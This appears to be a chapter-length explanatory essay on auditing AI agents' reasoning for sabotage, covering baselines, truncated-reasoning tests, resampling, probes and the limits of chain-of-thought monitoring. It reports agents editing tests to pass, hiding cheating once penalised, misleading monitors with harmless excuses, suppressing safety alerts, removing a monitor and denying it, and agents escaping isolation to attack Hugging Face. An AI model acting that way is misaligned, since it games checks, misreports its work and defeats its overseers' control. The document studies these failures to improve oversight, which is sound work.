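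A baseline of moderate size cannot show that a step is very rare. Suppose the company collects 200 honest runs and the agent never looks up the currency reviewer. If honest agents look up the reviewer in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance of seeing no lookups in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *n* = 200 and *p* = 0.015, this is about 5 per cent, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5 per cent, which would mean 150 innocent lookups in 10,000 honest jobs.

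An agent that takes thousands of steps will probably do something that it didn't do in any other run, whatever its purpose. The company can measure how often this happens by comparing each honest run with the other 199. If the average honest run contains three things found in no other run, three such things in the delivered trace are no cause for concern.

Language models also judge traces better when they can compare them with others. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) contains 517 human-checked traces covering 54 kinds of reward hacking. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 detected 45 per cent of the hacks when it judged each trace alone and 63 per cent when it saw several together. The mix of honest and cheating traces in a group affected the result, so a company cannot count on the same improvement from whatever baseline it has.

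### Following up what is left over

After the comparison, the company might be left with one lookup of the currency reviewer's name. It can then look at what the agent did with the result. If the agent wrote to the reviewer to ask whether it could drop a test, the lookup has an ordinary explanation that the company can check. The lookup is more worrying if the agent learnt that the reviewer was on leave and then submitted a change to the currency code the same day.

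Often the connection will be less clear. The company can then restart the agent from just before the lookup, remove the lookup and the reasoning about it, and let the agent finish the job many times, then do the same with the lookup left in. If the agent leaves the currency code thinly tested in 30 of 100 runs with the lookup but only 10 of 100 without it, the lookup probably affects how well the agent tests that code. As with the experiments on diagnoses, this would not prove that the lookup decided the choice in the original run.

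*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) describes this kind of resampling as an effective way to find causes, but notes that thoroughly analysing even simple behaviour can be too expensive with very large models. A company would have to reserve resampling for the few surplus steps that looked most useful to a saboteur.

A surplus step that changed nothing in this job may still matter in a later one. An agent that can keep notes between jobs might store the reviewer's name and use it a week later. The company should check what the agent saved as well as what it did, and give more weight to surplus information or access the agent keeps after the job ends.

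### Methods that researchers have tested

There seems to be no tested method for measuring how far written reasoning goes beyond what the task needs. The coverage score from Emmons and colleagues deliberately does not penalise a model for being verbose or for trying wrong approaches first. A chain of thought could therefore get full marks despite a long digression about the currency reviewer.

Benchmarks for overeager agents do measure excess, but in actions. Qu and colleagues count an operation *x* as overeager if

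*x* ∉ *A* and (*W*(*x*) ≠ ∅ or *S*(*x*) ≠ ∅),

where *A* is the set of actions that the user authorised, explicitly or implicitly, *W*(*x*) is whatever *x* changes, and *S*(*x*) is whatever sensitive information it reads. The definition leaves out intentions that the agent did not act on. It would also leave out the reviewer's name, unless somebody had listed the file containing it as sensitive beforehand.

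The closest thing to a tested version of the audit is a tool that Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, built to find misbehaviour that nobody has described in advance. It splits each trace into single actions, and a language model summarises what the agent did and its apparent reason, leaving out details of the particular project. The tool then places the summaries on a map, with similar ones close together. For each group of traces, it calculates

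difference at a point = density of this group's actions − average density of the other groups' actions.

A person then reads the actions from places where the difference is large.

In one test, the groups were different models taking Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code removed from a project. MiniMax-M2.5 had an unusual cluster of actions that searched the project's history, where it found the removed code and copied it. After the benchmark's maintainers deleted the history, the model's score fell from 50.0 to 18.8 per cent.

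In another test, Zhong and colleagues compared GPT-5's actions on ordinary programming tasks with its actions on versions altered so that it could pass only by cheating. Comparing a model with itself is closer to what the billing company needs. Clear cases of cheating made up 1.1 per cent of the actions on the altered tasks. A reviewer following the tool's suggested order would have reached the first one at about the fourth action, rather than about the ninety-first in random order. Over three tests, the tool reduced the number of actions to read by a factor of 6 to 23.

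These results support using a baseline even when a monitor can read every action. When the researchers showed Anthropic's Opus 4.6 an agent searching a project's history for the answer, the model called the search "a routine investigation step". It identified the problem only after they gave it a report of the exploit.

However, the method is better suited to finding patterns across many traces than to judging a single trace. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a rare misbehaviour may not form a visible cluster, and that one common to every group will not stand out. They also leave people to decide which unusual actions are wrong. A single lookup of a reviewer would probably go unnoticed among thousands of other actions. The summary might also give an innocent reason for the lookup, since the summarising model has to infer why the agent acted.

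### When the agent does too little work

When MiniMax-M2.5 copied in Commit0, it searched a history it did not need, yet it finished in 376 seconds, compared with 1,404 seconds after the maintainers removed the history. A model that cheats may need less reasoning than the task should require and still write a full and plausible derivation.

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this called TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation). The test cuts a finished chain of thought at several points, forces the model to answer immediately at each one, and records the score from the task's automatic checker. A model that took the answer from a leak can usually pass after very little of its reasoning, while one that worked the answer out tends to pass only near the end.

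The TRACE score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning used. With evenly spaced cut-offs, the average reward is a reasonable approximation. In the following example, the model answers five times at each cut-off, and the reward is the share of answers that pass.

| Share of the reasoning kept | Average reward with a shortcut | Average reward for honest work |
|---|---|---|
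| 20% | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 40% | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 80% | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average | 0.96 | 0.36 |

Both models pass with their full reasoning, so the final result does not distinguish them. But the model with the shortcut hardly needed the last four fifths of its reasoning. In that sense TRACE detects excess, although it doesn't show what the extra text was for.

Wang and colleagues set the threshold at the model's average score before reinforcement learning, when they assume it wasn't cheating. If that average were 0.45 in this example, they would flag the answer that scored 0.96.

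They tested the method on fairly small Qwen2.5 and Llama models that they had trained to exploit loopholes planted in the tasks. In some mathematics problems, the correct answer appeared at the start of the question, disguised as a problem number. In others, the checker accepted any negative number. For programming tasks, they either put the solution in the prompt and told the model not to use it, or had the checker accept any program containing the word "else". Where the answer had leaked, they identified cheating by replacing the leaked answer with a wrong one and checking whether the model still succeeded.

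The text monitor, which read the reasoning, was a larger Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters for mathematics and 32 billion for programming. Wang and colleagues compared the methods by F1 score, which is 1 if a method flags every cheating answer and nothing else. In one test, a model with 3 billion parameters answered questions with and without leaked answers. In mathematics, TRACE scored nearly 1.0 and the text monitor about 0.7. In programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the text monitor less than 0.1.

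An F1 score of 0.6 is much better than the monitor's but still poor. It could mean that the method misses four in ten cheating answers and that four in ten of its alarms are false. In a more realistic mathematics test, where only some of the training data had a loophole, TRACE scored above 0.8.

Some models cheated the checker that accepted negative numbers by working through the problem normally and then putting a minus sign in front of the answer. The text monitor did badly because their reasoning looked honest. TRACE caught these models because they also gave negative answers when forced to answer early, and those answers passed the faulty checker.

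Later research does not establish how well this would work on stronger models. *Self-Commitment Latency* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for a checker by comparing each early answer with the model's own final answer. The model, again with only 3 billion parameters, solved 50 school mathematics problems with and without a hint that gave the answer. It typically settled on its final answer after 3 per cent of its reasoning with the hint, and after 73 per cent without it. It settled later without the hint on 43 of the 50 problems. On easy problems, it sometimes settled early both with and without the hint.

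Boppana and colleagues also forced early answers, though not to look for cheating, and used much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion). On questions that mostly required recall, the models could often give their final answer almost from the start, long before a monitor could predict it from the text. On graduate-level science questions, the early answers were close to guesses and improved as the reasoning progressed.

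A strong model could therefore get a high TRACE score on an easy question because it already knows the answer. A threshold set using one model or level of difficulty may be wrong for another. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether TRACE catches cheating in models as large as the leading ones, so its good results on small models should not give a company much confidence that it works on a leading model.

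TRACE would catch some misconduct in the billing job. If the agent had found an old list of tests and invented a derivation for it, it could give that list after only a fraction of its reasoning. But an agent that intends to plant fault 6 still has to work out a good short suite. If the company stopped it a fifth of the way through, it would have no list to give, and its score would resemble the honest agent's.

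### Innocent reasons for doing more

Most excess reasoning has nothing to do with sabotage. A careful agent may look up a reviewer because it doesn't want to drop a test without permission, so a company that treated every such lookup as suspicious would discourage the caution it wants. The company can better distinguish careful agents from saboteurs if its instructions state whom to ask. An honest agent then has less need to look up a reviewer, so a lookup is better evidence of the agent's purpose.

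Agents also explore. The billing agent cannot know which files describe the tests until it has opened some that do not. *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) measures how widely an agent spreads its actions by

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of actions of type *i*. An agent that only ran tests would score 0. One that divided its actions equally between running tests, reading code, searching folders and reading old failure reports would score 2. A high score can reflect useful exploration, indecision or poor control over what the agent does next, so it is of little use for judging purpose without a closer look at the actions.

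Vague instructions are another cause. Qu and colleagues compared otherwise identical prompts with and without a paragraph stating what the agent was allowed to do. Without it, the rate of unauthorised action in Claude Code rose from 0.0 to 17.1 per cent with one model, GLM-4.6, and by 12 to 17 percentage points with two others. The researchers had picked these tasks by hand. When they also varied the files, the wording and other features at random, the effect with GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points.

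Lim and Neo found a similar effect by continuing real programming sessions, with a language model playing the user. The agent had to change a file that turned out to be read-only. It bypassed the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions, depending on the model. After the researchers added a project rule against editing such files or changing their permissions, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never did so, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 still did in 13 sessions.

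The billing company could make the same comparison by adding a rule against looking up reviewers and running the job again. If the lookups stop, the original instructions were probably too vague. But a saboteur might also obey the rule to avoid attention, so this result would not rule out sabotage. The benchmarks also don't establish that the excess they count is innocent. Lim and Neo instruct their judge to score an unauthorised destructive action whatever the intent behind it, so an agent trying too hard to help would get the same score as one with another aim.

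Some reasoning beyond what a task needs is only habit. Boppana and colleagues trained a small program to detect from a model's internal activity when the model had settled on an answer, then stopped the reasoning at that point. This cut the text by up to 80 per cent on the recall questions and 30 per cent on the science questions, with similar accuracy. If a model can write five times as much as it needs on an easy question, the length of its reasoning is no guide to its purpose. Wang and colleagues also found that the length of the reasoning did not distinguish their cheating models from the honest ones during training.

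For these reasons, the company should pay most attention to extra reasoning that is concentrated in one module, since verbosity and general caution should affect every module about equally. An agent that looks up all the reviewers is probably following a routine, but if it looks up only the currency reviewer, the explanation must have something to do with currency. Even then, the explanation may be mundane, such as a confusing test in that module.

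### Sabotage without a surplus step

An agent can sabotage the billing job while doing only what the job requires. It has to choose a short list of tests, and when two lists are equally good, a saboteur can pick the one that leaves the currency code with fewer tests. Choosing between the lists is part of the job, so there is no unneeded reasoning for the audit to remove.

The audit can find only the sabotage steps that the job does not require. If the job requires every step the sabotage uses, there are none to find. The harm then depends on how the agent carries out a required step, which a list of the steps does not record.

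The rest of the plan could work the same way. A month later, the company might ask the agent to update the currency code, and the agent could introduce fault 6 while making the edit. Somebody who checked the rounding would see that the edit was wrong, but somebody looking only for surplus steps would miss it, because the job requires the agent to read the code, edit it and run the tests.

An agent could also learn to leave out excess reasoning. Wang and colleagues expect that if developers penalised high TRACE scores in training, models would learn to cheat in ways that only work with the full chain of thought. An agent penalised for excess reasoning might similarly learn not to write down its interest in a reviewer.

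The audit is more useful against a saboteur that needs information the job does not supply, such as a reviewer's habits or the date of the next inspection. The company can increase that need by giving the agent less information. For example, if the company builds the matrix itself and withholds the empty rows, planting and testing faults goes beyond what the job requires.

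## Weighing a harmless explanation given in the trace

Suppose the billing agent finds two short lists of tests that catch the same faults, and picks the one with fewer currency tests. It writes that the currency tests are slow because they wait for exchange rates from an outside service, and that the company asked for a shorter run. An audit for excess reasoning would find nothing, because running time is sensible to consider. The agent has given a harmless explanation, meaning a legitimate reason that may be true or false, and the company has to decide how much to believe it.

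### Four origins of the same explanation

The explanation may simply be true. The agent compared the running times and chose the faster list.

The explanation may instead be a rationalisation, a reason given for a choice the model made on other grounds. The code comment about nobody maintaining currency conversion might have swayed the model, which might then have cited the running times because they were a sensible reason to give. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) recounts an experiment from Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), in which researchers rewarded two models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models often wrote false arguments for the wrong answer instead of mentioning the hint.

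Training can also stop a model from stating a bad purpose without stopping the behaviour. If a developer lowers the reward whenever a chain of thought mentions cheating, the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by not mentioning it. The model may then keep writing harmless reasons out of habit when the billing company uses it, whether or not anybody is reading.

Lastly, the model may be deliberately concealing its purpose. On Ward and colleagues' behavioural account of intention, this means it writes the explanation to keep the monitor from noticing what it is doing. If it were certain that no monitor would notice anyway, it might write something else.

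All four origins could produce the same sentence about slow tests. The sentence could be accurate in all four cases, because a saboteur with a true reason available does not need to invent one. If the company times the currency tests and finds them slow, it has ruled out only an invented or mistaken reason. But how the agent would act in other circumstances depends on the origin, and the company can create some of those circumstances by running the job again.

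| Origin of the explanation | If the company makes the currency tests fast | If the agent has good reason to think nobody reads its reasoning | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is true | The agent keeps more of them | It gives the same explanation | It also avoids slow tests in other modules |
| Rationalisation | The agent still drops them and finds another reason | It gives the same kind of explanation | Deleting the code comment changes the choice |
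| Training penalised stated bad purposes | The agent still drops them and finds another reason | It gives the same kind of explanation, out of habit | A copy of the model from before the penalty states its purpose more often |
| Deliberate concealment | The agent still drops them and finds another reason | It may state its purpose | Its explanations change when somebody mentions a monitor |

These are tendencies, and the origins can combine. For example, a model might learn during training to leave out its purpose only when its instructions mention a monitor, and its behaviour would then match the last row. Reruns cannot show why the agent chose this particular list. The company may also be unable to do all the reruns, since only the developer is likely to have a copy of the model from before the penalty.

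OpenAI had this problem with two of its coding agents in October 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026). A researcher had told one agent not to post anything in a workplace chat. The agent first reasoned that this rule did not cover automatic safety alerts, then reversed itself and had the alerts suppressed. It told the researcher only that no messages had gone out. The other agent removed a monitor during an engineering job and denied it when the user asked directly.

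The first agent may have read the rule too literally. The second agent's denial was false, which looks more like concealment, but language models also make mistakes about their own work. OpenAI had access to both agents' reasoning but could not tell whether they had failed to understand why monitoring matters or tended to evade it. It plans to run paired tests, resample the agents' actions from the same point, and examine their internal activity.

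### What happened when OpenAI penalised stated intent

The best-known evidence that training can separate a model's behaviour from its stated purpose comes from a 2025 paper by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. Their first result was encouraging. While OpenAI was training its most advanced reasoning model at the time, they had an older model, GPT-4o, read the traces. The model in training had discovered two ways to cheat on almost any programming task. GPT-4o caught 95 per cent of this cheating when it could read the chain of thought and 60 per cent when it saw only actions and outputs.

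The researchers then tested whether the monitor could also discourage cheating if it helped to set the reward. They trained a less advanced model on tasks that required changing a program so that failing tests would pass. The model could edit the tests, although it was instructed not to. The researchers counted a solution as cheating if it passed all the tests as the model had left them, but failed at least one after they undid the model's changes to the tests. This definition does not depend on the chain of thought, so they could still measure cheating if the model stopped writing about it.

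With no penalty, the model cheated more as training went on and wrote openly that it was doing so. By halfway through, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught nearly all the cheating. The researchers then trained the model with a reward given only if the solution passed the tests and the chain of thought did not set off the monitor. Under this rule, the model solved more tasks honestly and cheated less, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the share of cheating that the monitor caught fell to nearly zero. In a typical trace, the model discussed several ways to fix the program, mentioned some functions it wanted to check, and then edited a test so that it would always pass.

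Early in training the penalty had only good effects, but a developer would not know when to stop applying it. Baker and colleagues could see the change because they had built tasks in which a program could detect the cheating. A developer who relied on the monitor would have seen the alarms stop and might have concluded that the model had become honest. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that developers avoid putting strong pressure on the chain of thought, even if this makes their models somewhat less capable or more expensive to run.

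The danger is probably smaller for more complicated misconduct than this experiment suggests. Editing a test is so simple that a model can do it without writing about it, and this monitor had no access to the edits. Baker and colleagues expect a complex cheat to be much harder to carry out without open reasoning, though they also expect models to get better at cheating without it.

### Predicting when a penalty will hide the purpose

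Other researchers had trained models against monitors and found that the reasoning stayed readable, so later work looked for a rule that would predict the difference. It divides the reward into two parts:

total reward = reward for the output + reward for the chain of thought.

The reward for the chain of thought affects what the model writes, while the reward for the output affects the computation it does to produce a good result. The two rewards conflict if no chain of thought that scores well could also describe the computation that the output needs. For example, if training penalizes a model for mentioning cheating but the model can pass its tests only by cheating, it has to write about something other than what it is doing.

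Many rewards for the chain of thought do not conflict in this way. For example, a model rewarded for writing in capital letters can still write that it is going to cheat. Rewarding correct intermediate steps may even help, because a model that writes correct steps is more likely to reach a correct result.

The researchers tested the rule by training models on two tasks. In one, a monitor looked for reasoning about planting a backdoor in code. In the other, the model kept track of coin flips. Monitorability collapsed when the rewards conflicted and stayed high when they did not. Conflicting rewards were also much harder for models to satisfy, which may explain why some earlier experiments produced no hidden reasoning. The rule assumes that the model initially writes down the important steps of its work, and two tasks are limited evidence for it.

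The billing company can still use the idea when it asks a developer how the model was trained. A penalty on statements about damaging code would be fairly harmless if the developer had reliably stopped rewarding damaged code. If some damaged code still earned a reward, the penalty would have taught the model to leave the damage out of its reasoning. The developer may not know the answer. For example, OpenAI discovered that some graders used to train its recent models could see the chain of thought, which its own policy is meant to prevent. Its analyses found no clear loss of monitorability, but it could not rule out harder-to-measure effects.

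### How well models control what they write

Deliberate concealment requires a model to control its chain of thought, and until recently models were bad at this. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported results for 13 reasoning models on existing test questions with an added instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid certain words. Leading models obeyed in 0.1 to 15.4 per cent of traces. They often wrote in the chain of thought that they were breaking the instruction, but kept breaking it.

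Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, but control fell as models reasoned for longer. In one openly available model, it also fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. OpenAI concluded that this control was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time, but said it did not know why control was low or whether it would stay low. It added that monitorability could decline for other reasons.

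Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, as well as better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to write anything incriminating in it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and a later appendix on the cheaper GPT-6 Sol give the following results for chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens.

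| Model | Share of chains of thought that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 23.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The March figures are not exactly comparable with these, because the system card groups traces by length and uses only the question-answering tasks. Comparisons within the table are fair, though, and the increase is too large to dismiss. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found an increase in its own test, where Astra followed the instruction in 93 per cent of samples and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48 per cent. Astra's control still fell considerably when it had to reason for longer.

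The reassurance from March therefore no longer holds for at least one leading model. GPT-6 Sol, which came out the same month as Astra, has much less control, so the billing company needs the result for the model it uses. It also cannot assume that further training will reduce control, since Astra's control rose during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is still investigating why, and is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought.

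A model that can control its reasoning may not use that ability to mislead anyone, so the tests of monitorability are more informative. In tests where nobody asked Astra to hide anything, its chain of thought was less useful to a monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, mostly because Astra wrote less and left out evidence that the monitor needed. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more.

In two of these tests, however, Astra gave harmless explanations that misled the monitor. On some health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought justified them on grounds that looked independent of the opinion. On some programming tasks, it often described a rule-breaking workaround as ordinary modularisation, the practice of dividing code into separate parts. GPT-5.6 Sol more often wrote that it was bypassing the constraint. OpenAI comments that Astra's behaviour need not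 be deliberate and is consistent with an increase in motivated reasoning, which would make it rationalisation.

Other tests measured what Astra can do when asked to deceive. The researchers told it to get some questions about dangerous knowledge wrong on purpose and to avoid detection. A monitor reading the chain of thought caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly 100 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Mentioning the monitor without asking Astra to evade it had little effect on the monitor's performance. In a different test, where Astra had instructions to attack a decoy system, just mentioning the monitor made the monitor much less effective. Astra's reasoning therefore sometimes depends on who it expects to read it, as it would if Astra were deliberately concealing something. GPT-6 Sol did not react this way.

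The system card also reports that Astra took 53 per cent fewer seriously misaligned actions than GPT-5.6 Sol when OpenAI resampled 54,218 tasks from its own staff. In another test, researchers gave Astra secret mathematics problems that it could solve only by reasoning at length, and a monitor that saw the whole trace always noticed. OpenAI takes this as evidence that Astra cannot hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text. That result should reassure the billing company only a little, because choosing between two equally good lists may take no written reasoning.

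More recent assessments suggest that Astra is not an isolated case. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Jeffrey Wang, Aiden Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) report that reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can both increase a model's control over its reasoning. They expect monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent. The researchers call their measures imperfect proxies. According to Inc. Russia, they also caution that being able to alter reasoning does not prove deliberate deception, and in some tests the models with more control were no better at evading monitors. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes from the institute's own testing that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

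### How far a harmless account should lower the odds

The value of a harmless explanation depends on how often the model would have given itself away if it had been sabotaging the job. Let *r* be the share of sabotage traces in which the monitor finds incriminating reasoning, and *f* the share of honest traces in which it wrongly thinks it has found some. If the monitor finds nothing incriminating, then

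odds of sabotage afterwards = odds before × (1 − *r*) / (1 − *f*).

Suppose the odds are 1 to 100 before the company reads the reasoning, and *f* is 0.05. If *r* is 0.95, as it might be for a model that writes openly about cheating, a harmless explanation lowers the odds to 1 to 1,900. If *r* is 0.10, as it might be for a model that is good at concealment, the same explanation lowers them only to about 1 to 106.

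The numbers in this example are only illustrative, but the example shows that a plausible explanation is not reassuring in itself. If penalties in training have reduced *r* to *f*, a harmless explanation is not evidence either way, however detailed or sensible it is.

A harmless explanation can also persuade a monitor to overlook something it would otherwise have caught. *A False Average* (Shiromani and Richter, 2026) found that monitors often failed when the reasoning was truthful about the agent's actions but false about their purpose, and the actions alone revealed little. In an AISI simulation that Exame describes, a newer version of Astra looked for violations in traces from GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19 per cent when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it could also read the full chain of thought.

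In OpenAI's 2025 experiment, by contrast, reading the chain of thought raised the share of cheating that the monitor caught from 60 to 95 per cent. The results probably differ because OpenAI's model often wrote that it was cheating, which gave the monitor extra evidence. In the AISI simulation, the reasoning may have contained excuses instead. This is a guess, because the published figures don't include a sample size or an explanation of why the monitor did worse. The monitor also came from the same model family as the agent, and AISI warns that related models may have similar blind spots.

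The billing company can partly protect itself by having the monitor judge the agent's actions before reading the reasoning and again afterward, and keeping both verdicts. If the reasoning contains something incriminating, the company can act on it. If the monitor flagged the actions and then cleared them only because of the explanation, the company should check the explanation against evidence the agent did not write.

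### Checking the account against other evidence

The most direct evidence is what the agent's work does. To test the short list, the company can plant new faults in every module and run both the short list and the full suite. If the short list misses many more faults in the currency code than elsewhere, the company knows that its protection there is weaker, whatever the agent wrote about slow tests. Baker and colleagues used this kind of evidence when they undid the model's edits and reran the tests.

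Effects can establish that damage occurred and that a particular step caused it. They are weaker evidence of purpose, because a careless agent can cause the same damage, although where the damage falls can help distinguish carelessness from intent. Incomplete sabotage may have no harmful effect to find. OpenAI's tests indicate that highly destructive actions are usually incriminating enough without the chain of thought, whereas it is hard to distinguish deliberate underperformance from lack of ability by looking at actions alone.

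A separate analysis of the output can test whether the stated reason is enough to explain the choice. The company could give the two lists and the running times to an analyst who has not seen the trace, and ask which list someone who cared only about speed would pick. Speed does not explain the agent's decision if the rejected list is faster, and it explains little if the agent kept equally slow tests in every other module. If the analyst is a language model, it should come from a different family than the agent, so that it is less likely to share the agent's blind spots.

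If the agent's list is the faster one, the explanation passes the test. But this shows only that an honest agent could have made the same choice for the stated reason, because a saboteur could have waited for a case in which the list it wanted was also the faster one.

System records can sometimes show more because they preserve the order of events. Suppose the company's logs show that the agent settled on its list at ten o'clock and did not measure or look up any running times until eleven. Then the running times could not have been the original reason, unless the agent had guessed from their code that the currency tests were slow. The agent would seem to have added the explanation later, though the logs would not show whether it was rationalising or concealing.

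Records can also show what the agent had permission to do and whether it reported its actions truthfully. In the October incident, comparing the code before and after the job would show that the agent had removed the monitor, despite its denial, but not why it denied doing so. The agent must have no way to change the records, so the company cannot rely on notes that the agent kept itself.

Giving such records to a monitor helps, but it can still accept false excuses. In *Back to Basics*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) report 273 cases in which a monitor had described harmful behaviour but accepted a false excuse for it. Adding information about what commands had done and what the task allowed corrected 63 of them.

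The remaining source of evidence is the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it works. A probe is a small program trained on labelled examples to recognise a pattern in those numbers. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system that uses probes as a first check. Other models then review the agent's reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can study the full transcript and decide whether a person needs to intervene.

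If a probe for sabotage responds while the billing agent is choosing its list, the agent's internal activity resembles the activity in the examples labelled as sabotage, but the resemblance may have nothing to do with intent. If researchers made the examples by instructing a model to sabotage its work, the probe may have learnt to detect the instruction. If the sabotage examples discuss undetected faults more often than the honest examples do, the probe may have learnt to detect that subject, which an honest billing agent also has to think about.

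Shiromani and Richter found a similar reason for caution when they trained a probe on a monitor's activations. The probe recognised disguised cheating better than the monitor did in its verdicts, but a control experiment showed that this alone did not mean the monitor had detected more cheating than it reported. A probe can extract information from a model's activations that the model does not use.

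The company, or a developer acting for it if the model is closed, can test the probe on honest jobs in which the agent examines empty rows at length and reports all of them. If the probe responds just as strongly to these, it is detecting the subject of empty rows. If it responds only when the agent leaves out row 6, it deserves more trust, but it might still be responding to the omission itself, which could be an accident. To rule that out, the researchers would need examples of omissions they already knew to be accidental or deliberate, and Smith and colleagues argue that the field lacks reliable examples of this kind.

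## How investigators established the motive of the agents that attacked Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, investigators had to work out why OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These agents had done real damage, whereas the billing company is an invented case and most of the experiments so far used harmless substitutes for sabotage. Nobody disputed for long that the agents were responsible, but their motive was less clear.

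The fullest public account of the agents' motive is in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which tests what AI models can do and how they behave, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI gave the three researchers the agents' raw chains of thought.

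### The incident

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to see how well its models could hack. Each agent received a program with a known vulnerability and had to use that vulnerability to retrieve a flag, a piece of data that proves the attack worked. The instructions said that an agent would fail if it used any other approach. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from each other.

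ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs are impossible to attack through the intended vulnerability. Agents with impossible tasks looked for other ways to pass, and while looking, some found a way to leave messages for one another. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

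On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out from start to finish. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents four days later.

### Answers or information about the scorer

The obvious explanation was that the agents wanted to steal the answers to the ExploitGym benchmark. OpenAI wrote in its first public account, *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident*, that its models had inferred that Hugging Face might host ExploitGym solutions and had looked for secret information to cheat with. Hugging Face drew a similar conclusion in a later timeline. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its inference that the agent expected to find the benchmark's reference solutions on Hugging Face.

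Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that most of the agents were trying to learn how the scorer worked. The scorer is the automated process that decides whether an agent has passed. An agent that understood it might be able to trick it into accepting a cheat.

Both explanations predict many of the same actions. An agent looking for answers would search private datasets for benchmark material, and so would an agent curious about the scorer, because records of other models' attempts might reveal how the scorer judged them. OpenAI reports that the agents downloaded private files from CyberGym, a similar benchmark, but the downloads alone give little reason to prefer one explanation to the other.

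The agents' motive affects how to prevent another attack. If they wanted answers, OpenAI could reduce the temptation by keeping solutions out of reach. This would not help if they wanted to fool the scorer, because they would still have a reason to interfere with the test and with the records of what they had done.

### Agents that already had the answers

The best evidence that the agents did not attack Hugging Face to steal answers is that they could already produce the flags. Within an hour of the first message on the main board, one agent suggested a way to derive the flag for any task, and another later confirmed that the method gave the right result. The agents had this universal cheat within four hours, according to Greenblatt's (2026) short summary, which has the same title as the full report. The attack on Hugging Face began about two days later.

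The agents had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject any flag not obtained through the intended vulnerability, so they did not just submit their flags. They called an agent "poisoned" once it had seen its flag by other means, and sometimes warned newcomers not to look at theirs. But OpenAI had not set up this check, so any of them could have passed by submitting the flag.

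The agents had already secured the flags themselves when they attacked Hugging Face, so they must have wanted something besides the flags. This sequence happened to resemble the behavioural test of intention that Ward and colleagues propose, in which somebody secures an outcome in advance and sees whether the agent still acts.

This explanation depends on the agents' mistake about the scorer. Someone who knew how OpenAI scored the test, but not how the agents expected it to be scored, would have seen agents with winning answers go to great lengths to avoid using them. The investigators could explain this behavior because the agents had written, in their reasoning and messages, about the strict scorer they expected.

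The argument has a gap, because a flag is not a complete solution. An agent that expected a strict scorer might still have wanted to steal a working attack that used the intended vulnerability and repeat it to pass. Wijk and colleagues point out that many agents were very confident that their tasks were impossible, and an impossible task would have no such attack to steal. This is a good reply for those agents, but it does not cover all 700.

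According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation (22 per cent) have never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a task that some model had solved. This is strong evidence that the agents turned to the board because they could not pass honestly, but weaker evidence about how they meant to cheat, because an unsolved task may be hard rather than impossible, and an agent with a hard task has good reason to look for a solution.

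### Reasons the agents gave for joining

Wijk and colleagues also looked at the 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. They had a language model read each agent's transcript and label the reason or reasons it gave for joining.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
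| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
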